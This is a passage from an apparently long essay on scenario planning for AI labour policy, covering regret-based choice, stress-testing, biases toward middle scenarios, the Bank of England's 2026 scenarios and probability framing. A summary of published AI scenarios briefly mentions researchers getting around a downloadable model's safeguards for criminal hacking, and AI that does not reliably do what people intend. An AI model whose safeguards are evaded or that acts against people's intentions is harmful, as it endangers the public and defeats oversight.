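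Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret requires no probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, calls this less conservative than the *max-min* method, which chooses the policy with the best worst case. To see why, suppose that fast progress did 10 more units of damage whichever policy the official chose. The worst-case losses would become 25 for P, 16 for Q and 14 for R, and the max-min choice would change from Q to R. The regrets would stay the same, because no policy could have prevented the extra damage.

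If the official is willing to use probabilities, she can work out how likely fast progress would have to be to change her choice. Suppose fast progress has probability *f* and the other two scenarios are equally likely. The expected loss is then 1.5(1 − *f*) + 15*f* for P and 3(1 − *f*) + 6*f* for Q. These are equal when *f* is one seventh, so P is best only if fast progress is less than about 14% likely. Q is best between about 14% and 67%, and R is best above that.

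Q is the best choice whether fast progress has a 20% or a 50% chance, so she doesn't have to settle which is right. Q is also the best choice if she uses the LEAP panel's 23% for rapid progress as a rough probability.

### Finding where a policy breaks

If nobody can defend numerical estimates of the losses, the official can fill in the table with words. The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios for this kind of *stress-testing*.

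A retraining scheme has different weaknesses in different scenarios. In Slow Burn, one of the two slow scenarios, AI mostly displaces people in junior and routine jobs, or only reduces hiring. A scheme for laid-off workers would miss young people who never got a job. In Augmented Growth, where AI progress continues and many new roles appear, there are jobs for people to retrain for. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers and most of the profits go overseas, so the ministry might have many more applicants just as tax revenue becomes harder to raise.

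In the fast scenario, Take-Off, more training places might be useless if they prepare people for other office jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses retraining as an example of a proposal based on a bad analogy with past automation, since AI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. The official may find that her largest budget suits a medium scenario, and that the fast one requires income support instead.

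The group tests a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their incentives. The group reports changing its plans as a result. In one story, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist yet, so the writers added an earlier programme to develop it. They also warn that writing a story in detail can make it seem more likely than it is, and that a policy has to work in many other plausible worlds.

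The weak point may be how decisions get made. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes testing a university's published AI rules against scenarios in which AI becomes more capable in controlled steps. At each step, the tester checks whether the rules would let the university recognize the problem, give someone authority to act, apply a coherent procedure with safeguards, and revise the rules afterwards. Strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. The official could use the same standard, since a large reserve fund doesn't help if nobody has the power to release it.

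Once the official knows which future would make a policy fail, she can watch for early signs of that future and decide what she will do if they appear. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends policies that combine robustness with this kind of adaptability, and suggests using software to test them against thousands of scenarios. For the retraining scheme, one sign could be the share of experienced office workers among people claiming unemployment benefit. That share should stay low in Slow Burn and rise in Transformation Economy. She might have the standby contracts take effect once it stays above a set level for two quarters in a row.

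A trigger has to go off early enough for the scheme to expand before it is needed. If expansion takes eighteen months and benefit claims rise only six months before mass layoffs, a trigger based on claims is too late. Signs based on what AI can do would probably appear sooner, but they would also cause more false alarms, because employers may be slow to adopt AI that could replace their staff. The trigger's timing can affect which policy to choose, because Q's loss of 6 under fast progress assumes that Q expands in time. If it didn't, and the loss were 14, Q's largest regret would be 10, and R's largest regret would be the lowest of any policy.

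### Whether scenario work changes judgment

Stress-testing takes time, and there is little experimental evidence on whether it improves decisions. Much of the research tests whether scenarios make people less overconfident. Schoemaker (1993) reported two experiments on this in *Multiple Scenario Development*. MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. He suggested that scenarios counter overconfidence through another bias, the tendency to find detailed stories too believable, which makes people take more possibilities seriously.

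Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. Psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their long-range forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's result is harder to interpret because he had no control group, but the tasks also differed. His students chose issues they knew something about, while Kuhn and Sniezek's students forecast things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

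*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied people much more like the official. In three workshops at US transport agencies, planners, executives and other experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over thirty years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and then heard how every investment had fared in the others. In one workshop, 70% of judgments changed in some way, yet average confidence was 81% both before and after.

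How experts in that workshop changed their minds depended on which scenario they had worked on. When an investment looked useful in their scenario, 63% of their changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. When it looked wasteful, 69% were against it. This may be partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful. Even so, a department that gives its staff only the medium scenario to work through should expect them to favour policies that suit that scenario.

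After seeing all the scenarios, experts in the third workshop moved towards more flexible plans. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Nobody knows whether the flexible plans were better. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The 351 pairs of recommendations also came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be.

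*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in which answers could be scored as better or worse, and the scenarios made them worse. The researchers asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to produce. All the students saw sales for the past 20 weeks. Some also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

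| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so there was no trend to find. But the students seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If sales had just risen, the best case seemed to confirm a trend, and they discounted the worst case. Scenarios also didn't make the students less overconfident. Nearly all, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. Yet those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

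The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, since demand was constant and the stories contained no real information about it. A scenario about a supply dispute would be more useful to a company that might have one. But the official could easily make the same mistake. If AI progress has been fast in the months before she reads her briefing, she may think it confirms the fast scenario and refutes the slow one. Giving her both extremes won't necessarily move her toward the middle or widen her view.

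Seeing one scenario can also change what people forecast under its opposite. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best or worst case came true. Seeing the opposite scenario as well made their forecasts more extreme and made them more confident. An official who estimates job losses under fast progress might therefore give a higher number if she has just read the slow scenario. For stress-testing, it would be safer to have separate people score each scenario before they see the others.

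Training people may work better than giving them finished scenarios. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a project that trained people for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training included best and worst cases, but also taught people to question their assumptions and make their probabilities add up. Collins considers the project a rare example of improving judgment by teaching people to overcome their biases.

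### Paying for the extreme case

One objection is that a government can't afford to hedge against everything. Money spent on standby contracts for a future that never comes can't go to people who are unemployed now. In the illustrative table, Q costs 1 unit more than P under slow progress and 2 more under continued progress, and saves 9 under fast progress. The extra cost is reasonable if fast progress has a 20% chance, but not if it has a 5% chance. The official also has to compare Q with hedges against pandemics, floods and other risks that her AI scenarios leave out.

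A more serious problem with minimizing regret is that whoever writes the most extreme scenario can decide the outcome. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth scenario, extreme progress, with losses of 60 for P, 50 for Q and 10 for R. The largest regrets are now 50, 40 and 6, so the method switches from Q to R. It would switch even if the new scenario had a one-in-a-million chance, because it doesn't use probabilities.

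Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of a climate-economy model, built from the published literature, to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all versions. As the title indicates, that policy cuts emissions faster. Drawing the versions from published work makes it harder for one author to steer the result. But a policy's maximum regret comes from the version in which it does worst compared with the alternatives, so adding or removing a few versions could still change which policy is selected.

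Even the wording of a request can affect how extreme the scenarios are. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people for extreme values for outcomes such as coronavirus deaths in the United Kingdom. People gave similar values when asked for "probable" and "plausible" extremes, but more extreme values when asked for "surprising" ones. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking for "surprising" extremes because it broadens people's thinking. The wider range is useful for finding where a policy fails, but if the official then minimizes regret, the choice of adjective could determine her budget.

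She can limit this by working out how likely the extreme scenario would have to be to justify the change. If the original three scenarios share the remaining probability equally, R has a lower expected loss than Q only if extreme progress has at least about a 5% chance. The adviser who added the scenario should have to argue that its chance is at least that high. The same standard should apply to an adviser who wants to leave out the fast scenario as too speculative. Without it, P is the best policy in every remaining scenario, so leaving it out amounts to assuming that fast progress has less than a 14% chance.

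## Choosing how many scenarios to show

An adviser who adds or removes a scenario can change which policy looks best and which scenario is in the middle. Some planners avoid showing three scenarios to keep readers from favoring the middle one, since an ordered set of two or four has no single middle. This is reasonable for some sets, but an even number is not enough on its own.

### The advice against three

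The best-known warning about using three scenarios comes from Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he wrote that people new to scenarios will pick one of the three as the middle or most likely and treat it as a forecast, which makes the other two useless. He admitted that planners often end up with three anyway.

In the second of his two 1985 articles about Shell, Wack objected to three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because managers can't resist using the middle one as a baseline. He saw a similar danger in a pair if one looks optimistic and the other pessimistic, since managers assume that reality will fall between them and settle on a midpoint. He preferred "one plus two", meaning a surprise-free scenario that shows where managers' existing expectations are fragile, and two others built around the most important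 uncertainties. Since he recommended three scenarios himself, his objection was to putting scenarios on a single scale, whatever their number.

The advice also appears in central banking. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, credits it to Charles Goodhart, a former member. Goodhart warned that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate if people wrongly assume that the middle one is central.

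These warnings, like the Shell veterans' memories of managers taking a "middle way", come from people who had watched scenarios being used, so they count as some evidence. But none of them is based on comparing the plans that similar people made when shown two, three or four scenarios. The closest evidence comes from experiments on shoppers and donors, and it supports Wack's version better than Schwartz's.

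### What happens in larger and wider sets

Ekström (2018), in *The (Un)compromise Effect*, tested whether people need to see a middle option, using a real fundraising campaign that mailed 63,494 people. Some letters suggested giving $10, $50 or $100. Others suggested $10, $50, $100, $250 or $500. A third version suggested only $10 and $500. Every letter also had a blank space for any other amount.

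In the five-amount letter, $100 was the middle suggestion instead of the largest, and more people gave $100, as the compromise effect predicts. More people also gave $100 when the letter suggested only $10 and $500, so they must have written in that amount themselves. The average donation also rose with the wider range, whether or not the letter included the amounts in between.

Ekström concludes that suggested amounts save people the effort of working out what is appropriate, and that two informative end points are enough for this. An official who reads only a slow scenario and a fast one can similarly imagine a medium one. Where she places it will depend partly on how far apart her advisers placed the other two, but they may not be able to predict her choice. For example, the midpoint between $10 and $500 is $255, but donors moved towards $100.

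A donor can reasonably take a suggested gift of $500 as a sign that large gifts are welcome. The extremes in a set of scenarios are usually less informative. The Government Office for Science, for example, wanted "stretching" scenarios that would make policymakers question their assumptions, so the gap between its slowest and fastest scenarios reflects that purpose as well as the evidence.

Adding scenarios can instead lead people to choose more extreme ones. Across the nine studies in *Seemingly More Extreme*, with 9,671 participants, people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. Large sets tend to have several options near each end, so an option that would be the most extreme on a short list has others like it and no longer feels extreme. The effect appeared in both hypothetical choices and choices with real consequences, and for activities as well as products. It was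 weaker for some large sets, depending on which options they contained.

People in these studies still avoided what felt extreme, but the larger set had changed which options felt that way. If the official's list of budgets also included 400,000 and 600,000 retraining places, 500,000 would probably look less drastic. Adding a second fast scenario might likewise make the first look less extreme. That would be useful if readers were dismissing fast progress only because it came at the end of the list, but an adviser who wanted a large budget could use the same method to make it look moderate.

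How the items differ also matters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Consumers Go to Extremes* describes three studies by the marketing professors John Gourville and Dilip Soman. They distinguished between products that offer more or less of the same things, such as computers that get faster as they get more expensive, and products that offer different things. A car dealer, for example, might have a sporty model with four-wheel drive and a luxury model with leather seats and a sunroof but no four-wheel drive. Shoppers tended to choose a computer in the middle as the number of computers increased, but with more cars to choose from, they tended to choose either the most basic one or the one with everything.

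Gourville argues that people find both choices hard and look for a way to simplify them. With computers, they can rule out the cheapest and the most expensive. Cars can't be compared on a single scale, so people choose to have as little or as much as possible.

This suggests that when scenarios vary along one dimension, going from three to five could make readers more likely to choose something near the middle. If the scenarios differ in kind, a reader who can't compare five complicated futures may settle for "nothing much will change" or "everything will change". But Gourville and Soman studied what people wanted to own, and preferring a future doesn't make it happen, so applying their findings to scenarios is a guess.

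Together, the experiments suggest that leaving out the middle scenario doesn't stop readers from looking for one. When shown two scenarios at opposite ends of a scale, readers can choose a point between them. When shown four on the same scale, they can choose one of the two inner scenarios, which both look safer than the ends. To make the middle less attractive, an author has to address the scale as well as the number of scenarios.

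### From two scenarios to five or more

The number of scenarios should depend on the decision. Advisers should show an official two separate scenarios if the two would lead her to different choices or expose different weaknesses in a policy. They can merge the two if each policy does about as well in one as in the other. If a policy could fail in a way that no scenario includes, they should add a scenario that includes it.

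Two can be enough when a decision depends on one question with two very different answers. The official might need to know whether AI will mainly replace junior staff or mainly experienced staff, because school leavers need a first job and fifty-year-old accountants need a second career. She may decide that AI could replace both, but that is a third future with its own problems, not an average of the other two. A slow scenario and a fast one would be a worse pair, since she could easily imagine the medium one herself. Showing only two also leaves her time to test every policy against both, and Shell eventually settled on two.

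Three scenarios suit an author who has a forecast and is willing to label it, because a reader who chooses the middle one is then doing what the author intended. Wack's "one plus two" can also work if the author explains how the surprise-free scenario could go wrong. The worst arrangement is probably a slow, a medium and a fast scenario with no indication of whether the medium one is a forecast, because the layout suggests that it is.

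Authors often get four scenarios by crossing two uncertainties. If the official's advisers cross slow or fast AI progress with slow or quick adoption by employers, they get four combinations, none of which is the middle one. Scenarios built this way aren't necessarily useful, as Wack's early attempt in France showed, and the method gives an implausible combination as much space as a likely one. If the four scenarios instead run from very slow to very fast, a reader can reject both ends and average the other two.

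Five or more scenarios can cover more combinations, which helps analysts looking for weaknesses in a policy. But comparing three policies across five scenarios takes fifteen judgments, and across ten it takes thirty. A minister with twenty minutes to read a briefing will probably skip most of these comparisons and rely on the headings.

One solution is to write many scenarios but show only a few at a time. Taylor recommends copying the European Central Bank, which keeps a library of scenarios and continuously reviews them so that policymakers can use them quickly when a new risk appears. The official's advisers could keep a dozen and show her the two or three that matter most for her current decision. This would give them a lot of influence over what she sees, so they should write down why they chose those scenarios and which they left out.

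Once people have chosen a set of scenarios, they should check whether the scenarios still vary along only one scale. Adding a second feature doesn't help if it always changes in step with the first, as when slow progress always comes with few job losses and fast progress with many.

### Where the middle lies in three published sets

Three published sets of AI scenarios illustrate how much structure could matter. The OECD published four scenarios in February 2026, and the Government Office for Science published five in June. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The last column of the table is a judgment about how people might read each set, since nobody has tested this.

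| Set | Structure | Where the middle lies | What a hurried reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating progress | Between slowing and continuing progress | Progress will slow down a little |
| Government Office for Science | Three trajectories, with two, two and one scenarios | The second trajectory, or the third scenario on the list | Progress will continue and workers will adapt |
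| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios, each with two endings | No single place | It could go well or badly |

The OECD's set has an even number of scenarios, but they all lie on one scale, the speed of progress. Someone who rules out the two ends is left with slowing progress and continuing progress. Recent progress has been very fast, so continuing progress could change a great deal by 2030, though it may sound like a future in which little happens. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by the research organization METR that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or about 180 times as long.

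For the original British scenarios, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and identified five major uncertainties. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update follows the same method but treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty.

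The number of scenarios in each trajectory doesn't indicate its probability, because the experts were not voting on which futures were most likely. But a reader who sees two slow scenarios, two medium ones and one fast one could easily think that fast progress is a remote possibility. In Take-Off, the only fast scenario, AI systems also pose severe risks and don't reliably do what people intend. Readers who find that hard to believe may dismiss fast progress too. A second fast scenario, in which people keep AI under control but many still lose their jobs, would separate the two issues. Judging by the experiments on larger sets, it could also make fast progress seem less extreme.

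Pairing two scenarios in the second trajectory is a better design. An official who chooses the middle trajectory finds both the new jobs of Augmented Growth and the mass displacement of Transformation Economy, and still has to ask which one her policy can cope with. But if she chooses the third of the five scenarios, she gets only Augmented Growth, the more comfortable of the two. Swapping their order would put Transformation Economy in the middle without changing the text of either.

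The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios differ on two variables, so they can't be ordered along a single scale. One is whether AI that automates research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off. The other is whether a single dominant actor controls the development of advanced AI or many compete. The two endings show that these conditions don't determine the outcome.

In the first scenario, Plateau, progress has slowed by 2027, and a fictional company called FrontierAI tries one last time to revive it with an enormous training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors lose interest, and AI becomes an ordinary and widely available tool. In the other, the system is a breakthrough. A rival releases a similar one that anyone can download, researchers get around its safeguards, and criminals use uncensored copies for hacking. A reader can't plan for the average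 of these endings because the training run will either succeed or fail.

In one ending of the second scenario, Big AI, AI workers drive growth while labour and ethics suffer. In the other, a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. So this scenario doesn't offer a simple choice between a good ending and a bad one either. This makes it harder to choose a middle option, but the official has ten endings to read. If she reads only the summary of Plateau, which describes AI hitting technical limits, she won't learn that one of its endings begins with a breakthrough.

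The OECD and the Government Office for Science both offer their scenarios as a "baseline", meaning a common starting point for other people's analysis. Economic forecasters often use "baseline" for the future they forecast, so a reader from a finance ministry could easily think that one of the scenarios, or some average of them, is the expected one. "Common set of test cases" would be clumsier but harder to misread.

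### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England tried publishing three scenarios without a forecast in April 2026. There is an unusually good record of what happened next because the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee publish their individual views. The committee sets Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, and aims for inflation of 2%.

The Bank of England traditionally published a central forecast, with a *fan chart* showing uncertainty as bands that widen over time. In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting. According to *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026), he recommended retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios, and giving less prominence to the central forecast, which assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets. He also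 wanted the Bank's staff to identify and explain large forecast errors (Bank of England, *Forecast Evaluation Report*, 2026).

The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* included a central projection, which it described as a reasonable baseline for the views of most of the committee. In that projection, inflation returned to about 2% from April. Then a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The next edition, in April, presented three scenarios, and the Bank stated that none of them was a central projection.

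| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

*Second-round effects* occur when higher energy prices lead workers to demand higher wages and companies to raise other prices. Oil peaks at the same price in A and B but falls more slowly in B.

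The Bank used letters instead of names such as "mild" and "severe", but the order is still obvious. B is the middle scenario, though it is much closer to A than to C. For the second quarter of 2027, its inflation rate is 0.3 percentage points above A's and 2.4 points below C's. B is the only scenario in which inflation ends up on target, which could have made it look like the outcome the Bank was planning for.

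The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) includes the members' statements, in which three of the nine favoured scenario B. Andrew Bailey, the governor, and Sarah Breeden put most weight on it, though Bailey expected slightly smaller second-round effects. Clare Lombardelli put more weight on it because she found it more realistic than A. Dave Ramsden gave equal weight to A and B. Taylor thought the likeliest outcome was close to A or a little above it.

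The other four did not adopt B. Megan Greene thought its second-round effects were the lowest likely and that inflation might end up between B and C. Catherine Mann expected larger second-round effects than in any of the scenarios, and Huw Pill thought the risks in all three were on the high side. Swati Dhingra was not strongly attached to any of the energy price scenarios. B had more support than A or C, but a majority of the committee did not treat it as their main expectation.

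Lombardelli preferred B because she thought energy prices would stay higher than in A and there would be some second-round effects. Her reason was also unrelated to B's position, but the published statements don't show whether being in the middle made B more attractive to anyone.

News reports left out some of the qualifications. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reported that Bailey thought B was the most likely outcome, which is a fair summary of "most weight", but the excerpted account of B gave the Bank's inflation path without his adjustment to it. In May, the market news site investingLive labelled the scenarios mild, moderate and severe, but summarised only B in detail. The summary followed a remark by Dhingra that policy seemed tight enough to avoid raising interest rates if B came true, though she was not predicting that it would.

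In its *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026), the brokerage firm Pepperstone interpreted the Bank of England's scenarios mainly as a sign of how uncertain the outlook was, and less as an attempt by the Bank to signal what it would do.

The best evidence about financial markets comes from the Bank of England's *Market Participants Survey results* (2026), which covers 88 responses from early June. The median forecast for the Bank's interest rate at the end of 2026 was 3.75% under scenario A, 4% under B and 4.5% under C. When the Bank asked for the most likely rate without specifying a scenario, the median was 3.75%, the same as under A.

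That seems to show that market participants were not using B as their forecast, but their other answers are mixed. They also gave a probability for each possible interest rate. On average, they gave 3.75% the highest probability, 38%, but rates of 4% or higher together got slightly more than half. The mode of the average distribution therefore matched A, and its median matched B. Their median inflation forecast was 2.9% one year ahead, as in A, and 2% three years ahead, as in B. Even an answer of 4% wouldn't prove that someone believed in B, since a person who expected either A or C might give 4% as a compromise.

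The committee relied less on B at its next meeting. In the June minutes, published in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), only Ramsden and Greene mentioned it in their statements. Ramsden still gave A and B about equal weight. Greene used B to test a decision. If the Bank assumed B and second-round effects proved larger, inflation would stay above target for the whole period. If it raised interest rates early and the effects proved small, the economy would be only slightly weaker. She voted to raise rates because the first mistake would be worse, without having to claim it was more likely.

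Committee members favoured scenario B most often, and some outside accounts gave it special prominence, but neither the Bank nor the market treated it as an agreed forecast. The case gives Goodhart's warning some support, but much less than if most readers had taken B as the Bank's prediction.

### The forecast that the Bank left out

Five days after the June minutes appeared, Taylor published Scenario T (for "traditional"), the path that the Bank's usual method would have produced. It used the energy prices implied by futures markets, as in A, and the Bank's standard assumptions about second-round effects. He also included Scenario M, from an earlier speech by Greene. That scenario combined B's energy prices with stronger second-round effects. He used a grid to show how the five scenarios relate.

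| Energy prices | No new second-round effects | Central view of second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As futures markets imply | A | T | |
| Higher for longer | | B | M |
| Sharp rise | | | C |

B is at the centre of the grid and T, the traditional central forecast, is at the edge, so a reader who took B to be the forecast the Bank had left out would have expected too much inflation. Taylor placed A, T and B fairly near the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Bank staff estimated from options prices that C's energy prices were at about the 95th percentile. The three published scenarios thus included two near the middle, one far above it and none far below it.

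B was the middle scenario because the Bank included an extreme scenario on one side but not the other. If the Bank had added a scenario in which the conflict ended quickly and energy prices fell sharply, A and B would have been the two inner scenarios. If it had replaced C with that scenario, A would have been in the middle. Readers would have learned nothing new about the likelihood of B from either change.

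The grid also shows why the scenarios form a line despite having two uncertainties. A, B and C are on the diagonal because second-round effects get stronger whenever energy prices rise. This makes economic sense, since a larger energy shock is more likely to affect wages and other prices, but it means readers can't tell how much of the difference between the scenarios comes from each cause. Taylor had all nine combinations plotted to separate the two causes, and acknowledged that the result was more transparent but somewhat less simple. The extra lines made little difference over the first year and more in the second and third, so the best number of scenarios may also depend on how far ahead decision-makers need to look.

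Taylor concluded that the Bank should be more flexible about how many scenarios it publishes and should give some guidance about their probabilities. He thought the usual three scenarios (central, better and worse) were too limited when the risks are large or lopsided. But he also defended the central forecast. He thought that every scenario departs from a central case, so the forecast exists even if the Bank doesn't publish it, and that other people will provide a central view if the Bank doesn't.

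He is right about scenarios that economists make by changing the assumptions in a forecasting model. His argument applies less well to AI scenarios like the British ones, which started from combinations of uncertainties and had no central forecast to change.

The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* brought back a central projection, presented as a "reasonable baseline" alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one. Readers again saw three scenarios, but now they knew that the middle one was the forecast. The committee also told them that inflation was more likely to exceed the projection than to fall short of it, which gave them a reason not to plan for the middle one alone. The Bank had left out a forecast in April because of exceptional uncertainty, and it had more information by July, so the change doesn't show that the April set had failed.

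In November, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* projected that inflation would rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027, compared with 3.2% in B and 5.6% in C, and the committee raised its interest rate to 4%. B may still have been a reasonable guess in April, because energy prices at the 95th percentile should occur about one time in twenty, and the 5% was still a projection.

But the new outlook didn't match C either. Energy prices had risen a great deal, but there was still little sign of second-round effects. If that continued, the outcome would belong in the bottom left of Taylor's grid, which none of the April scenarios covered. The official's advisers could leave a similar gap if AI progress and adoption always speed up together in their scenarios. They would have no scenario in which AI improves quickly but employers take years to use it. In that future, a retraining scheme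 that started as soon as the technology was ready could run out of money before the layoffs began.

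## Giving probabilities to scenarios

Taylor advised the Bank of England to give some guidance on the probabilities of its scenarios, which revived an old argument. Readers supply their own probabilities when planners publish scenarios without them, but publishing probabilities risks turning the most likely scenario into the plan. Climate scientists argued publicly about this in 2001.

### The climate dispute

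In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families, without giving any of them a probability. A year later, it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without some idea of the odds. A 20% chance of 5.8 °C of warming calls for a different response than a 0.1% chance. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, people who knew less would have to guess them.

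Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. They replied that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that emissions in 2100 depend on what people choose to do over a century. They feared that probabilities invented by experts would hide the uncertainty.

Part of this objection can be answered, because a forecaster can give a probability for a one-off event as a measure of how strongly she expects it, and can make it conditional on what people choose. The IPCC's scenarios already assumed that governments would adopt no new climate policies. The labour official's advisers could likewise estimate the chance of mass displacement if the ministry does nothing new. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss, because when there is little evidence, a probability mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions, and a reader who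 sees only "23%" can't tell how much evidence is behind it.

But Schneider was right that people would guess the probabilities. The IPCC called its six illustrative scenarios "equally sound", which is easy to misread as equally likely. Three of the six came from one family, a world of rapid economic growth. A reader who treated the six scenarios as equally likely would give that family a 50% chance, while one who treated the four families as equally likely would give it 25%. Readers also sometimes settle on an extreme scenario rather than a middle one. Many people called the highest of the four emissions pathways that researchers used in the 2010s "business as usual", even though it assumed a very large expansion of coal.

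Giving scenarios probabilities can lead an official to plan only for the most likely one. Suppose her advisers give slow progress 28%, medium progress 49% and fast progress 23%. If she plans only for medium progress, she has about an even chance of being wrong. Using the earlier table of losses, she would then choose Policy P, which mostly involves waiting. If she instead uses all three probabilities to weight the losses, P has an expected loss of 4.5 and Policy Q, with its standby contracts, has 3.7, so she would choose Q.

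### How grouping changes the numbers

Probabilities also depend on how the author divides up the possibilities, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated it for judged probabilities in a 2005 *Management Science* paper. They proposed that people start by splitting the probability evenly over the possibilities they are shown, then adjust too little for what they know.

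Someone who starts this way gives a lone fast scenario 20% if it is one of five. If the author groups the same five into three trajectories, as in the British set, fast progress starts at 33%. How much of this difference survives depends on how far people adjust. In a simple model,

judged probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × considered belief

where *n* is the number of groups and *w* is the weight that the even split keeps. Suppose the official would give fast progress 5% if she had never seen a list, and *w* is one half. She will say 12.5% after seeing five scenarios and about 19% after seeing three trajectories. Q becomes better than P when fast progress reaches about 14%, so the grouping alone could change her policy.

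Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found the bias both when people judged separate events and when they judged ranges of a continuous quantity. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers' knowledge of AI may protect them less than usual when the question is about the whole state of the world in 2030.

Grouping affects choices as well. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, offered people the same options but varied which ones they listed separately and which they grouped. In one version of a charity question, three animal charities each had their own line and three environmental charities shared one. The other version reversed this. People could pick any of the six in both versions.

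| What people chose | Participants | Share when listed separately | Share when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal charity to receive $10 | 299 | 85% | 53% |
| One of three riskier gambles | 199 | 22% | 7% |
| Giving a stranger at least $2 out of $10 | 801 | 73% | 54% |
| An indoor chore rather than an outdoor one | 201 | 82% | 44% |

The first three experiments involved real money for some participants, and the chores were imaginary. People in the charity experiment also chose films, books and magazines, and a category gained an average of 36 percentage points when its items were listed separately. In the money-sharing experiment, people first picked a range for their gift, with either the small gifts or the large ones split into several ranges. Almost half gave nothing or exactly $5. Among the others, who probably had no ready-made answer, 76% gave at least $2 in one version and 32%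 did in the other.

An even split can't explain these results, because each person made only one choice. Tannenbaum and colleagues also considered whether separate listing simply draws attention to an option. People chose unpleasant chores more often when they were listed separately, which counts against this explanation, since more attention should put people off unpleasant options. A further experiment with 154 people supported another explanation. On average, people thought options were 23 points more popular when they were listed separately, and this belief statistically accounted for about half of the effect on their choices.

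Readers of the British set could make the same inference and dismiss its only fast scenario. But the participants in these experiments were choosing what they wanted, so the effect on what people expect could be much larger or smaller.

### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows that much can go wrong with a question even when forecasting specialists write it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys, which drew on 339 experts. One question described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios in a separate survey, and the table is based on its summary of them.

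| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take an expert a day | AI can do almost all those that take five days | AI surpasses every human freelancer |
| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

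On average, the panel predicted that 28% of panellists will choose the slow-progress scenario as the best match in 2030 and 23% will choose rapid progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress. The researchers reported averages because three medians need not add up to 100%.

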